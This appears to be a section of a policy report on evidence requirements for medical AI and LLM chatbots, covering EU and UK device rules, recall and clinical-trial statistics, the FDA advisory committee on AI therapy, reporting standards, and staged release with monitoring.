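The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no general exemption for software that advises clinicians. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if one could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess products in class IIa and above.

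Article 61 requires every manufacturer to carry out a clinical evaluation, which is a documented assessment of the clinical evidence. For class III and implantable devices, this normally has to include a clinical investigation, meaning a study of the device in people. Manufacturers of lower-risk software can often rely on published research, stored patient data or evidence from an equivalent device. A clinical investigation doesn't have to be randomised or measure whether patients get better.

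The EU's Medical Device Regulation doesn't cover general-purpose or wellness software, so Europe has much the same gap for chatbots as the United States. The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping for many medical devices. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. A month later it also proposed simplifying the Medical Device Regulation, including Rule 11.

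Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older European rules. Some software that needs a notified body in the EU can stay in class I in Britain, so the manufacturer can self-declare compliance. Britain also accepts many products with EU certification. Since June 2025, it has required manufacturers to monitor products on the market more closely. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) asks for evidence that a digital product's claimed benefits can be achieved in practice, but its framework guides health service buyers and is not a condition of sale.

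### Counts of clinical evidence

The share of authorised AI devices with clinical testing is more than half or close to zero, depending on what counts as testing. The higher figure comes from *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which counted devices whose public documents mention any clinical performance study, including studies of stored data. The lower figure comes from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), which looked for registered trials.

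The usual starting point for research on LLMs is a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 studies published up to early 2024. Its main result, as reported in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, is that only 5% of the studies used real patient care data. The much larger review by Chen and colleagues is the newest update.

| What researchers counted | Period covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
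| AI devices with a reported clinical performance study (Ren and colleagues) | Authorised by August 2024 | 505 of 903 (56%) |
| AI devices linked to a registered trial (Abulibdeh and colleagues) | Authorised by 5 December 2025 | 34 of 1,357 (2.5%) |
| AI devices linked to a trial with patients' health as its main outcome (Abulibdeh and colleagues) | Authorised by 5 December 2025 | 3 of 1,357 (0.2%) |
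| Medical LLM studies with real patient data (Bedi and colleagues) | Published by early 2024 | 5% of 519 |
| Medical LLM studies with real patient data (Chen and colleagues) | January 2022 to September 2025 | 1,048 of 4,609 (23%) |

Three devices is a minimum. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on FDA's summary pages, so they would miss any trial that began after clearance or that the company didn't mention. Their set includes no trial conducted solely in one country outside the United States, so it seems to have missed the Swedish MASAI trial, although FDA has cleared the product that MASAI tested. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be only about 2% of devices.

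Differences in method may also explain part of the rise from 5% to 23% in LLM studies. The two reviews had different criteria, and Chen and colleagues used an LLM to help classify the studies. But a separate review of 187 studies, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found a similar share (24%). In another 26% of those studies, the reviewers couldn't tell where the data came from.

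### Missing studies and recalls

Devices without clinical testing have been recalled more often. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a clinical study (2.6%), compared with 17 of the 218 without one (7.8%) and 13 of the 180 whose documents left the matter unclear (7.2%). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reported that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, and that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Both studies used the FDA's list, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

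The kind of product explains some of this gap. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as a scanner overheating. After adjustment for such differences, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical radiology product was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost completely.

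The link is plausible, but the raw figures don't show that requiring clinical studies would cut recalls by two-thirds. Companies that run studies may be more careful in other ways. Recalls also reflect only the faults that someone noticed, and people may be least likely to notice faults in a chatbot whose bad advice leaves no trace in a hospital's records.

### The advisory committee on AI therapy

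On 6 November 2025, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. The committee consists of outside experts, and FDA doesn't have to follow its advice. At the time, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition.

FDA first described a hypothetical prescription chatbot that gives therapy at home to adults with major depression. The committee wanted trials that compare it with something stronger than a waiting list, because people on a waiting list know they are receiving nothing, and almost any attention can look effective by comparison. Members also wanted the trials to exclude few patients, measure how well patients function in daily life, and count the crises the chatbot fails to recognise. Testing would begin with a clinician overseeing the chatbot and proceed in steps.

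One question in FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) is whether benchmarks or "model-based evaluation" could be an alternative way to demonstrate benefits and risks. Neither of FDA's two summaries records the committee endorsing this. In the public session, two speakers from MIT proposed using simulated personas to see how chatbots handle a crisis. They presented this as a stress test for unusual cases, a use that the evidence on simulated patients supports fairly well.

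The committee asked for stronger evidence as the hypothetical product became more autonomous. For a non-prescription version that would diagnose and treat depression on its own, members wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses and extensive data from randomised trials. They also called for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period, and for large trials in children before any paediatric use.

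Therabot, a chatbot built by Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth, has already been through a randomised trial. Jacobson told the committee that symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly. Staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the result applies to a chatbot under human supervision, as with AMIE in Boston.

FDA doesn't appear to have issued guidance specifically on generative AI therapy since the meeting. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* describes the agency as just beginning to develop a framework. Committee members had asked for a precise distinction between therapy and wellness, but the wellness guidance issued two months later still relies mainly on what the company claims. A chatbot that offers to "manage stress" could therefore be regulated differently from one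 that offers to treat anxiety, even if their conversations are nearly identical.

In December 2025, FDA also announced the TEMPO pilot programme, which covers digital devices for several chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Selected companies can ask FDA not to enforce some requirements while they supply their devices to a Medicare payment programme and collect data on how patients do. Some of the evidence is therefore gathered after release instead of before it.

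### What researchers have to report

Reporting standards are checklists of what a paper should disclose. Journals can require authors to complete them, but they don't set a minimum quality of evidence. A study based on ten invented cases can comply fully if it describes the cases properly. The main standards for medical AI cover different stages:

| Standard | Stage | Disclosures most relevant to simulation |
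| --- | --- | --- |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Developing or testing an LLM for a medical task | Where the test data came from, the model version, the prompts, and who judged the answers |
| CHART (2025) | Testing a chatbot that gives health advice | How researchers developed the questions, whether patients helped, the exact prompts, the dates, and whether each question began a new conversation |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First small-scale use in live care | Who the users were, their training, how often they followed the advice, changes to the system, and errors or harms |
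| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Planning a trial | The AI version, the skills its users need, and how its output will affect decisions |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reporting a trial | The same details as they turned out, plus an analysis of the AI's errors |

None of the five reporting guidelines appears to have an item specifically for simulated patients. TRIPOD-LLM and CHART cover them only indirectly. Authors who follow these two guidelines should disclose that the test data were artificial and publish the prompts, which would reasonably include the instructions to the model playing the patient. DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI assume real clinical use. They require authors to describe who operated the system and with what expertise, which would reveal a stand-in provider.

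A paper could therefore follow CHART and still leave out much of what determines how useful a simulated patient is. Readers need to know which facts the patient could withhold, what ended the conversation, and whether anyone compared the simulator's results with those from real people. In the Oxford study, only that comparison revealed the simulator's weakness. Requiring authors to report such a comparison, or to state that they had none, would add only a sentence to most papers.

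### The argument over requiring trials

At the committee's public hearing, Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen called for rigorous trials of any AI therapy tool. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research wanted randomised trials and argued that 510(k) was the wrong route for such products. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that existing policies deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools, and that people turn to AI because they can't get other help.

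Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at the company Atman Labs, argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that stronger evidence is needed before AI triages patients on its own. They argue that the most encouraging studies left out the patients who matter most for safety. In one study of an autonomous primary care system, the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the cases where the AI was confident enough for them to be included, and in 87.0% of the excluded cases.

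The evidence of danger that Sivanathan and colleagues present is partly simulated. In 1,000 artificial consultations about headaches, researchers cut the information available to LLMs from a complete history to 20% of it. The share of cases that a model identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Like other simulated failures, this result shows a fault but not how often it would matter in practice. Sivanathan and colleagues ask for stress tests on both validated synthetic cases and real patients, which is less demanding than a randomised trial.

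Some harms can be found without a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system deployed in more than half of American hospitals, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Researchers discovered this by comparing the model's scores with hospital records, which someone could have done before the hospitals relied on it. Other harms appear only in use, as when nurses in Thailand discouraged patients from having their eyes screened.

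The opposing argument is that trials delay useful products and finish after the software has changed. An invented example helps show when this is persuasive. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of preventing 3 serious harms per 1,000 patients a year, and a 20% chance of causing 6. Releasing it to everyone would prevent

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2

harms per 1,000 patients a year on average. Alternatively, a health service could test it for a year on 5% of patients and release it only if it works. It would then prevent 0.06 harms in the first year and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 in each later year.

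If the tool stays in use for four years, testing first prevents about 7.3 harms and immediate release prevents 4.8. If a new version makes the result useless after 18 months, testing first prevents 1.3 and immediate release 1.8. The break-even point is about two years, so much of the dispute is about how long a result stays useful. Evidence about how patients and staff behave may outlast the version tested, which favours the trial. A product more likely to cause harm than this one would also favour the trial. The calculation assumes that, without a trial, nobody would discover that the tool was harmful.

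### Staged release with monitoring

A middle position is to release a product to a limited group, monitor the results, and expand only if they are good. FDA already lets companies agree with it in advance on some future software changes, so that those changes don't each need a new application. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Jacobson told the committee that developers would have to keep testing their own systems, with FDA auditing the process.

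Monitoring works only if harms come to light. Suppose a harm affects a share p of patients and someone reports a share r of those harms. The chance of receiving no reports from n patients is

(1 − p × r)^n,

so by the rule of three, silence is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3/(n × r). After 3,000 patients without a report, the limit is 0.1% if every harm gets reported. If only one in ten does, it is 1%, or 30 patients harmed without anyone raising the alarm.

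Current reporting gives little confidence that problems with a device will be reported. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A company that releases a chatbot in stages would therefore do better to contact a random sample of users than to wait for complaints, and to try especially hard to reach people who stopped using it.

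Even complete reports can't show whether patients would have done better without the tool. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, mentioned the stepped-wedge design to the committee as one solution. In this design, every clinic eventually gets the tool, but researchers choose the order at random, so the clinics still waiting provide a comparison. The developer has to record which version each patient used and either hold back major updates or treat them as a new stage.

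Someone also needs the power to stop the release and a rule, set before they see the results, for when to stop it. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed FDA could keep up with products that change constantly. Companies have little reason to monitor their products voluntarily. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward clearance and that insurers often pay for cleared devices even without evidence that patients benefit. Companies would have a reason to monitor if continued clearance or payment depended on the data.
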